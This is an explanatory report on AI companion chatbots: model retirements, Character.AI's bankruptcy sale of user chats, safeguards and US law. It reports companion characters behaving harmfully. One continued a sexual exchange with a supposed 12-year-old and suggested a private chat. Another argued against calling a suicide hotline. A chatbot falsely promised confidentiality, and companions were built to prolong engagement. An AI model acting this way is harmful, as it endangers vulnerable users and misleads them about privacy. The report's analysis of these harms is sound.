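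Users may also believe that nobody else can read their chats. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, found that Character.AI's chatbot called itself "a safe, confidential space" when people asked about privacy, according to Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The chatbot was only producing words that a confidant would be likely to say, whereas a therapist who promises confidentiality has a duty to keep the promise. The company's actual commitments were in its privacy policy, which the office called "ambiguous".

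### How a company can change a character without touching its memory

The character a user knows depends on the model, the stored text and the service's rules, and a company can change any of them separately.

| What the company does | What stays the same | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model | The character card and chat history | The character knows the same facts but has a different manner |
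| Adds a content rule | The card, the history and perhaps the model | The character turns down something it did yesterday |
| Deletes or shortens the memory | The card and the model | The character sounds right but has forgotten the user |
| Closes the service | Only what the user has exported | Nobody answers |

To the company, a new model is a routine upgrade that may do better on every test, but the user judges it by whether the character is still the same person. The old messages may preserve some of the character's manner, since models tend to pick up the style of the conversation they are given. But the old messages can't restore a kind of scene that the new rules forbid.

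### Replika in 2023

Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Companions that had been affectionate for months began to change the subject when users flirted. Many users wrote on Reddit that their partner's personality had gone, and the community's moderators posted links to suicide prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

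De Freitas and colleagues found in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that the change made users feel their companion was no longer the same one. Users who felt this way tended to mourn the old companion and value the new one less, and experiments gave similar results. This helps explain why restoring a feature may not fully repair the damage for users who think they have lost the original companion, not just a function.

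The study can't fully separate grief from customers' anger, because some users had also lost something they had paid for. Reddit posts also overrepresent people with strong feelings. The change reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparable group who kept the old version.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that many ChatGPT users liked for its warmth. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning, but after users protested, it restored the model within days for paying users. OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be hundreds of thousands of people because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

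In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest over the loss of GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. Posts from a protest can't show how many users were attached, but the finding suggests that advance notice and a period when both models are available would help, even if the old model still had to be retired.

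Keeping every old model available isn't clearly kinder to users, because newer chatbots have generally handled explicit talk of suicide better. The version a user loves may also be the least helpful to them in a crisis. Old models also cost money to run. Both studies recorded reactions close to the event, so they are weak evidence about how long the distress lasted.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

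Replika and ChatGPT stayed open, but closure was a real possibility for Character.AI. On 12 October 2026, the company behind it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. It had attracted little interest before it filed, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). Users could still export their data or delete their accounts.

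The first dispute was over whether Character.AI could sell the chats. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Under US bankruptcy law, if the policy prohibited the sale, the court could approve it only after holding a hearing and appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises on the effects. The US Trustee and dozens of states asked for an ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not insist.

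By 18 November the court had agreed to an independent review, as Oregon's justice department announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026). The ombudsman must report on privacy problems and propose protections before any assets are transferred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Meanwhile, the company had found an opening bidder, whose offer sets the price that others must beat. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC came into existence on 13 November, and Character.AI selected it the next day. They signed a contract on 16 November to sell the app, models, brand and users' chats for $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the terms that mattered most to users:

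- The sale depended on a court order allowing the chats and account data to move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- The order also had to protect the buyer from liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale.
- Character.AI made promises about user consent, age checks and minors, but they expired when the sale closed.
- The buyer made no commitment about privacy or safety afterwards, and the order could not impose duties it hadn't accepted.

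On 23 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). They pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its own policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Federal law also bars companies from sharing the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Under the contract, the buyer could ignore requests to delete data and pass the chats on to another owner without telling anyone. The data included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given users it flagged.

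The attorneys general also had doubts about the buyer. The contract named no investors and required the buyer to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the bidder and its $350,000 break-up fee, and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

Character.AI asked to keep the buyer's backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose its investment strategy, as Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The judge refused, and in the last week of November he approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) covers this ruling, the latest on the platform's sale.

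The auction went ahead, and the company announced the result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. In a large concession to the states, the company said that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer. The judge has yet to approve either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The company hopes to complete the sales around the end of the month.

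The company also says the buyer is committed to its privacy standards. A condition in the court's order would protect users far better than this statement, because users or the states could enforce it.

### Are there really 21 million users?

The attorneys general refer to chats from more than 21 million US accounts, but headings in the Illinois and Oregon statements give the figure as 21 million users. The number comes from a complaint that Kentucky filed against the company in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states told the bankruptcy court in October that the complaint relied on the company's own records, which showed more than 21.6 million US accounts.

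Not all of the 21.6 million US accounts belong to current users. The US Trustee's filing gives 12 million monthly active users worldwide. Even if all of them were American and had one account each, 9.6 million US accounts would go unused in a typical month. But unused accounts can still hold chats, so 21.6 million is a reasonable measure of how many sets of American records are at stake, though it leaves out users in other countries.

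The 2.1 million accounts counted as minors' belong to users who declared that they were under 18, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026), so the count leaves out children who entered a false birth year to appear older. Removing these accounts would leave about 19.5 million, some of which would still contain children's conversations. For example, a user who joined at fifteen in 2023 is now an adult, but their chat history includes conversations from when they were a minor. The states want the sale to exclude chats that people created as minors, but the company has promised to exclude the accounts of "under-18 users", which may not cover someone who has since turned 18.

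### Who gains if the chats move?

Character.AI says that the transfer is not a sale to a data buyer and that the information has to move so people can keep their characters and histories. This is a fair point, because blocking the transfer of all chats would protect users' privacy but also erase the memory of every companion on the platform.

The Consumer Federation of America has warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026). A new owner can keep the characters running and also use the conversations for advertising.

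Most of this conflict would go away if the company asked each user whether to transfer, export or delete their chats. Active users spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, so they would see the question quickly. People who abandoned their accounts years ago gain nothing from continuity, and the company could delete the chats of those who don't reply. The buyer would lose some data but very little of the working business. The clause ruling out further consent is in the contract for the buyer's convenience, and it gives users little that a simple question wouldn't.

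Exporting chats is of limited help because the user gets a copy of the text but not the model. The user also usually can't see a character's full definition if somebody else wrote it. Another model could use the exported text to attempt an imitation of the companion.

### Running the model at home

An open-weight model on the user's own computer avoids most of these problems. The chats stay on the user's disk, so a bankrupt company can't sell them. The developer can stop distributing the model but can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, and the weights don't change unless the user changes them. Someone who wants the same character in ten years can keep the model file, the character card and the chat history together.

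Many people who use open-weight models run them through an outside host, which receives the conversations they send from a chat program such as SillyTavern. If one host drops a model, another can offer it, but the user has to trust each host with the text. Even a home setup can leak chats if the owner accidentally opens it to the internet, as the exposed roleplay servers showed. Home users are also responsible for their own backups, without which a disk failure can permanently erase a companion.

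The greater drawback is that no company can notice when a user starts talking about suicide and step in, check whether the user is a child, or correct a model that encourages a delusion. Small models that fit on a home computer may need such correction more often, since they went along with delusions far more than GPT-5.5 did in the delusion experiment.

How much protection a home user gives up depends on the service they would otherwise use. In the 2026 crisis test, general assistants referred suicidal users to help much more reliably than companion services did, so someone who leaves a general assistant for a home model may lose a useful safeguard, while someone who leaves Character.AI or Replika may lose much less. For an adult writing private fiction, the home model is probably the better choice if they can manage the backups. For a teenager, or an adult who turns to the character when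 they feel suicidal, the company can't see the chats, so a friend or relative may be the only person able to notice a problem.

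## Which safeguards work, and whom do they miss?

No safeguard protects everyone who needs it, but some work much better than others. General assistants already refer most suicidal users to help, so companion services could do the same. Training a model to hold safe values has cut harmful answers from small models, though nobody has shown that it works for companions. Filters block some harmful text but don't change the character that produces it. Evidence is weak for session limits and for reminders that the character isn't human, and age checks let many minors through. Nearly all of these measures depend on a company, so they do little for people who run models at home.

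### Filters on what the model writes

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that checks each reply before the user sees it. If the reply falls into a banned category, the service blocks it or has the model write another.

Filters on character platforms miss many unsafe answers. In the platform study by Wei and colleagues, even characters that were supposed to avoid adult content failed on nearly half of the questions about it. They did worse on most other subjects, so the filters probably have some effect. The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the typical platform gave unsafe answers to about 80% of the questions. Companies may put more effort into filtering sexual content than crime, although some kinds of question may be easier to deflect.

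Blocking one message also does not stop the conversation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a Character.AI chat, quoted in a bankruptcy filing, in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. The platform filtered a message during a sexual exchange, but the character, who claimed to be 21, carried on and suggested moving to a private chat. The whole conversation should have stopped, so removing one message was not enough.

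A reply can also be dangerous without containing anything a filter would ban. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier test of a suicide-themed character, which acted offended when the tester wanted to seek help from people and argued against contacting a suicide hotline. A filter that looked for descriptions of suicide methods would not have caught this. A platform could check its riskiest characters more strictly, using a classifier like the one Wei and colleagues built, but that still depends on recognising this kind of harm.

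### Crisis detection

A crisis detector scans the chat for signs that the user may be in danger. The model can then break character, ask whether the user is safe and give a helpline number. Some services also have staff who review the chat and may contact a parent.

In the 2026 crisis test, general assistants referred suicidal users to help far more often than companion services did, which shows that companion services have room to improve. But the users were simulated, so the test can't show how many real people would call the number they were given.

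Alerts to parents are less reliable so far. Brinsa reports that in October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, tested ChatGPT using accounts for four 13-year-olds, each linked to a parent's account in a different country. It used each teenager's account to ask 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. The British and Irish parents received warnings within 15 minutes after the questions turned to suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had received none five days after the test. None of the warnings concerned eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's initial replies to those questions harmful.

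Four accounts are too few to show how often alerts fail, and OpenAI questioned whether the group applies its method consistently to different products. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, did receive an eating-disorder alert in its own test a month earlier, but it got alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive history. Waiting for more evidence before sending an alert may reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who opens a new account during a crisis.

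False alarms are a serious problem because real crises are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 chats involves a real crisis, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any actual service. Out of 100,000 chats:

real crises flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

share of flags that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

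Only about 1 flag in 22 points to a real crisis, even though the detector sounds very accurate. Dark fiction could make this much worse because so many of its characters talk about death. If that led the detector to flag 10% of ordinary chats, only 1 flag in 106 would be real.

A second check reduces false alarms but also dismisses some real crises. Suppose reviewers keep 90% of the real cases flagged by the original detector and dismiss 95% of its false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be real, but the system would miss about 15 in every 100 crises instead of 5.

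The response should therefore depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. Asking 2,093 people whether they're all right takes most of them a few seconds, so a single flag is reason enough to ask. Locking an account or telling a parent needs more evidence. The same problem limits detectors of overreliance, which also look for rare behaviour.

### Training a model to hold safe values

Training changes the model itself, so it doesn't rely on a separate program to recognise danger. SaRFT tries to preserve a model's refusals while it learns a character. Pang and colleagues (October 2026) instead train the model to take on a safe person's values, hoping those values will carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

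The researchers had a large model invent an honest, kind and principled person, then answer about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires as that person. The model also turned the questions into everyday scenes, such as an invitation to a new neighbour's gathering. The researchers added 240 refusals of harmful requests and fine-tuned small models on all of this data. For comparison, they trained other copies of the small models on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests.

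| Model | Unsafe answers before training | After ordinary safety training | After safe-role training | Harmless requests fully answered: ordinary, safe-role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30%, 54% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24%, 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24%, 36% |
| Qwen 3 4B, already safety-trained | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 57%, 66% |

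Llama and Gemma gave fewer unsafe answers and fewer needless refusals after safe-role training than after ordinary training. Safe-role training also held up better in a test that bypassed the model's opening refusal, where Llama's unsafe answers rose to 17%, compared with 43% after ordinary training.

The bottom row shows a less encouraging result for Qwen 3, which had already been through safety training. The safe role left it with more unsafe answers than ordinary training did. People who roleplay with general-purpose models mostly use ones that have had safety training, so they might gain little from the safe role. Even the safe-role version of Llama did not fully answer 46% of the harmless requests. Those requests contained alarming words, as most crime fiction does.

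Pang and colleagues also tried describing the safe person in the prompt, without training. On another small model, this reduced unsafe answers from 37% to 33%, while training reduced them to 19%. A line on a character card telling the character to behave responsibly may therefore reduce unsafe answers much less than training would.

The experiment didn't test whether the models keep their safe values when they play a character, which is the most important question for companions. It included no long roleplay, such as playing a jealous lover for hundreds of messages. Ideally, a model would play a murderer as a decent actor does, and stop when the user is really in trouble.

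### Session limits

A session limit interrupts or ends a chat after a set time. It is simple to apply, but there is little evidence that it helps, because nobody has randomly assigned companion users to a time limit and measured whether they slept better or saw more of their friends.

Limits on session length would also restrict the wrong people. The survey by Milton and colleagues suggested that people who feel dependent may check in often without staying long. A two-hour limit would miss them and interrupt a novelist in the middle of a chapter.

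A sudden cut-off could hurt people who are already attached. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. Services that limit use should at least warn people first, and they shouldn't end a chat while someone is talking about suicide.

Voluntary breaks may be better, but some companions make them harder. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions ended every turn with a follow-up question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and talking about it made him feel better. The conversation could naturally have stopped there, but the companion asked him to say more. When another user left for school, his companion asked to hear about his day that night. A friend might ask the same things, but not after every sentence. Companies could tell the model to let conversations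 end, which would be less intrusive than a timer.

Limits set by parents can also fit a child's needs better than a fixed rule can. Ambrose (2026) opposes legal time limits but supports tools that let parents set their own. Ambrose wrote the paper, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank.

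### Reminders that the character isn't human

Some services regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI, on the theory that this will make them less attached. The main problem with these reminders is that nearly all users already know they are talking to an AI.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. On a 100-point scale, people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot either. In every group, at least 98% knew they had talked to an AI.

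A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the aim of changing their minds, and their opinions moved only 6.3 points. A short political argument is very different from a year with a companion, but the result suggests that notices work when they give people new information. A companion app might do more good by disclosing any instructions its characters have to keep the user talking.

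Labelling a chatbot as AI can matter when people might otherwise think it is human. In two randomised studies with 492 people, AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotional conversations, but only when participants believed it was human (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*). Someone who opens Replika already knows it is an AI, so a label has no false belief to correct.

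Reminders could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, the public health researcher who studied Replika users, and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so stressing this could lead them to confide more and become more attached. Isolated people may also feel lonelier when reminded that their only source of support isn't human. In the worst case, the researchers fear, a suicidal user's wish to leave this world could grow stronger after a reminder that the companion can't exist in it.

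This argument draws on related research, and no trial has shown that reminders cause such harm. But their benefits for companion users are also unproven, so the researchers' advice to study when reminders should appear is sensible. A notice at the start of a chat seems unlikely to hurt many people, but a pop-up while the user is confiding in the character is riskier, unless the user has begun to believe that the character is a real person.

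### Age assurance

Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age. The weakest method is asking for a date of birth. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, notes that users of Character.AI can easily enter a false one.

Other services estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the estimate is based on when people use ChatGPT, how old the account is and what age the user gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT blocks sexual roleplay and graphic violence, among other things. An adult can reverse this by proving their age with a selfie or an official document. The estimate can change, so OpenAI may move someone to the teenage version after months of adult use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults this happened to, but gives no error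 rate.

Measured error rates are scarce. One comes from the classifier that Namvarpour and colleagues used to find posts by teenagers on Reddit. It missed 26% of the posts labelled as teenage, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the others. Suppose a platform with 10,000 minors and 90,000 adults had the same error rates:

minors missed = 10,000 × 0.26 = 2,600

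adults wrongly flagged = 90,000 × 0.016 = 1,440

A real platform might do better than the classifier because it has months of behaviour to work with instead of a single post. But it might do worse if teenagers try to seem older so they can keep a companion. The age labels in the Reddit test were also unverified.

Stronger checks can drive away users who worry about their privacy. One user in the same study left a platform that asked to verify their face, because they were afraid of being hacked or identified. People who tell a companion about their sex lives have good reason to worry about attaching their face to the account.

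Ambrose instead proposes a setting that a parent would turn on once to mark a device as a child's. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it, and adults wouldn't need to prove their age. But the setting would miss children whose parents never turn it on and children who borrow someone else's phone.

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and gradually reduced the limit (Fortune, 2025).

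The company also introduced new age checks, one of which estimated users' ages from the characters they chose, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. That method could easily mistake an adult who likes cartoons for a minor, or a fourteen-year-old who prefers vampires for an adult. Minors could still make images, reread old chats and play "Stories", in which they make choices in a guided narrative.

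Some teenagers were very upset when Character.AI banned users under 18. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes a 13-year-old who said she was losing her memories with the bots, and another teenager who "cried over it for days". Others had used the characters for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, some users supported blocking sexual content for minors but wanted to keep the comfort and the creative writing. These accounts show distress at the time of the loss, but not whether the teenagers were better or worse off six months later.

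There is also no good count of where minors went after the ban. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users on Reddit, found people discussing other platforms by name and sharing tools for moving to them. But it didn't look specifically at minors or the ban, so it shows only that users are familiar with the idea of moving.

The ban's effect on a teenager depends heavily on where they went next. In Wei and colleagues' tests, run before the ban, 13 of the other 15 platforms gave a higher share of unsafe answers than Character.AI. A teenager who moved to one of those 13 probably ended up with less protection. One who switched to the teenage version of ChatGPT, or stopped using companions and talked to friends instead, may well have benefited. We can't tell whether the ban made minors safer overall without knowing how many did each.

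### Adults at risk and people who run models at home

Age checks don't protect adults at risk. One simulated user in the 2026 crisis test, a 68-year-old widow, received harmful replies. Companies could let adults turn on the protections they give teenagers, such as stopping characters from claiming to love the user. This would help people who know they are vulnerable without restricting everyone else, but it would miss those who don't recognise the problem.

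For someone who runs an open-weight model at home, the only possible safeguards are the model's training and the chat program. An unmodified general-purpose model may be a reasonable start. Each of the seven open-weight models that Wei and colleagues tested gave unsafe answers to fewer than 25% of the questions, while the safest character platform did so for 39%. But those models weren't playing characters, and a role or further fine-tuning can weaken their safety. Several were also too large for most home computers, and smaller models did badly in the delusion experiment.

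Better training would have to come mostly from developers before they release a model. Cost is no great obstacle, since Pang and colleagues trained a model with about 4 billion parameters in under five minutes on one professional graphics card. But developers can't make people keep using the safer version.

The chat program could run a small crisis detector on the user's computer and show a helpline number without sending the chat to anyone. The user could switch it off, so it would work only for people who want it. Someone who knows they have bad nights could also write instructions while they are well, asking the model to leave the story if they talk about dying and tell them to call their sister. Models follow instructions in a prompt less reliably than behavior they were trained on, so it would be wise to tell the sister about the plan too.

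## What do laws and courts require?

In the United States, the states have written most of the rules for companion services, and most of these rules protect minors. California has required companion services to have a suicide protocol for all users since January 2026. In 2027, California and New York will begin to restrict how characters treat users under 18, for example by barring characters from acting like a girlfriend. Adults have fewer protections, and hardly any of these rules clearly apply to someone who runs a model at home.

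### What California already requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot by its abilities. It is an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. A system can meet this definition even if the company doesn't sell it as a companion. In *Adam's Law* (2026), the lawyers Eichen and Leong therefore expect the definition to cover some general assistants.

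Every service must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the service must tell users that they are talking to an AI. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break.

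The rule on sexual content for known minors is narrow. A company must take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. The rule doesn't clearly cover sexually explicit written scenes.

Anyone who suffers an actual injury because a company broke this law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't set a minimum success rate for the suicide protocol. The law was already in force during the mid-2026 crisis test, in which Character.AI and Replika rarely gave crisis referrals to simulated users with a suicide plan. The test can't establish that either company broke the law, but it suggests that requiring a protocol doesn't ensure that it works. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but those counts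 won't include the crises a chatbot missed.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed 13 bills on children's online safety. One puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16. SB 1119 is the most important for companion models. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to the nonprofit news organisation CalMatters. OpenAI supported the bill.

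GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the final text, which keeps the definition from SB 243. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. On the web, companies will probably need something like a face scan or an identity document, because the state's proposed rules don't accept a user's own statement of their age.

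A service that excludes minors has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but escapes most of the other duties. From 1 July 2027, a service that admits them must start with these settings, which only a parent with a linked account can change:

| Feature | Default for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| One continuous session | At most one hour |
| Total chat time per day | At most two hours across the company's companion chatbots |
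| Push notifications | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off, with exceptions for ages 16 and 17 |

A 16-year-old can reopen a saved story as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The text doesn't include this allowance for a 14-year-old, who may need a parent's help to continue a saved story.

The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from engaging in 14 listed behaviors with a child, including simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks, and asking for gifts as a condition of the relationship. The evidence is better for the ban on discouraging breaks than for the limits on memory and time.

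If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the measure's text requires it to notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or both. CalMatters reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat, but under the text they may provide the crisis-line connection instead. If a company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chats for at least three years.

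### Safety plans and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children, a company must assess the risk of physical, financial, severe psychological and privacy harm, as well as unlawful discrimination. It must also describe how it tested for these harms, take reasonable steps to reduce them, and publish a child safety policy. These steps could catch some problems early, such as a model update that makes characters worse at recognising an eating disorder.

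An independent auditor must then check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before launch if the product launches after that date, and again every two years. The company must publish a summary and send another to the attorney general.

But companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. They still have to carry out the risk assessment, but no one independent has to check it. The exemption probably covers most specialised companion services. The winning bid for Character.AI's business, for example, was about $32 million, which would be remarkably low for a company with $500 million in revenue. The first audits will therefore probably cover large general assistants, although companion services did much worse in the crisis test.

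Under SB 1119, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each child affected by an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue for damages if the company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or the chatbot's behaviour. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Adults can't sue under SB 1119 for their own injuries, but they can still sue under SB 243.

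SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors on 1 January 2027, but its own protections for them don't start until July. California law may not require the three-hour break reminders during those six months, though the suicide protocol remains in force.

### New York's ban on a dozen features

New York already had a companion law, in force since November 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the law's definition is based on features such as memory of the user and unprompted questions, and California's definition is slightly broader.

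On 28 October 2026, the governor signed a much wider law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), or S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers any generative AI system that takes part in conversation and "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". That describes nearly every modern chatbot. It exempts systems for customer service or internal business use, and tools for research, efficiency or technical help that can't respond on other topics.

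For users under 18, the law bans 12 "unsafe" features:

- suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority
- offering personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattery
- unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions
- using personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
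- deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature
- other features that simulate companionship, as the attorney general may specify
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help
- putting engagement ahead of safety
- sexually explicit content

Read literally, the first item would end most roleplay for teenagers in New York. A model couldn't play a detective, because a detective is human, or a dragon, because a dragon is alive. It could perhaps still narrate a story about them in the third person, because it wouldn't be presenting itself as the character. The January draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), went further and would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I".

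Some of the bans could also make a chatbot less helpful in a crisis. If a 15-year-old mentioned suicide last night, the model apparently couldn't use that information this evening, because the text, unlike California's restriction on memory, has no exception for safety. The ban on unprompted questions about emotions might also make a company hesitate to let a character ask a user who is playing a sad knight whether they feel sad themselves, though the company could argue that the question responds to what the user wrote.

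*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, as saying it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue more detailed rules, which could solve some of these problems.

Adults can still have companions with all these features, but the company must first confirm that they are adults using an approved method, not just their word. It must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

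Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B. Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and algorithms trained on that data. The January draft would also have let injured people sue. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves and they did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the harm unless the company proved otherwise. Without that presumption, a family that sues under ordinary injury law has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

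### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

The House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act, a child-safety package, by 267 to 117 on 29 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the bill would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The bill includes no duty of care and doesn't expressly override state AI laws, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could limit stronger state protections.

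The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a tougher package on 5 August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that it would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots. It would also require technology companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. The vote sent the main bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, to the Senate floor, but the House and Senate would still have to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In late October, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

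The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The commission issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The study can inform later enforcement but doesn't create new duties. Character Technologies was the only specialised companion company on the list, which left out Replika's owner.

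### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death produced the best-known ruling on companion chatbots. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, argued that the First Amendment protected its characters' words, as it protects dialogue in films and games. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wasn't persuaded that words were speech just because a language model produced them.

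Conway left open the possibility that chatbot output is protected speech, and she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. She also let the family treat the app as a product in claims about its design, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Under this approach, a missing age check could count as a defect even if a gloomy story might not.

Whether the law protects a model's output as speech matters to adults who write fiction. Without that protection, a state could ban dark or erotic roleplay much more easily than it could ban a novel. Protecting users' right to read and take part in roleplay would prevent this without giving the software any rights.

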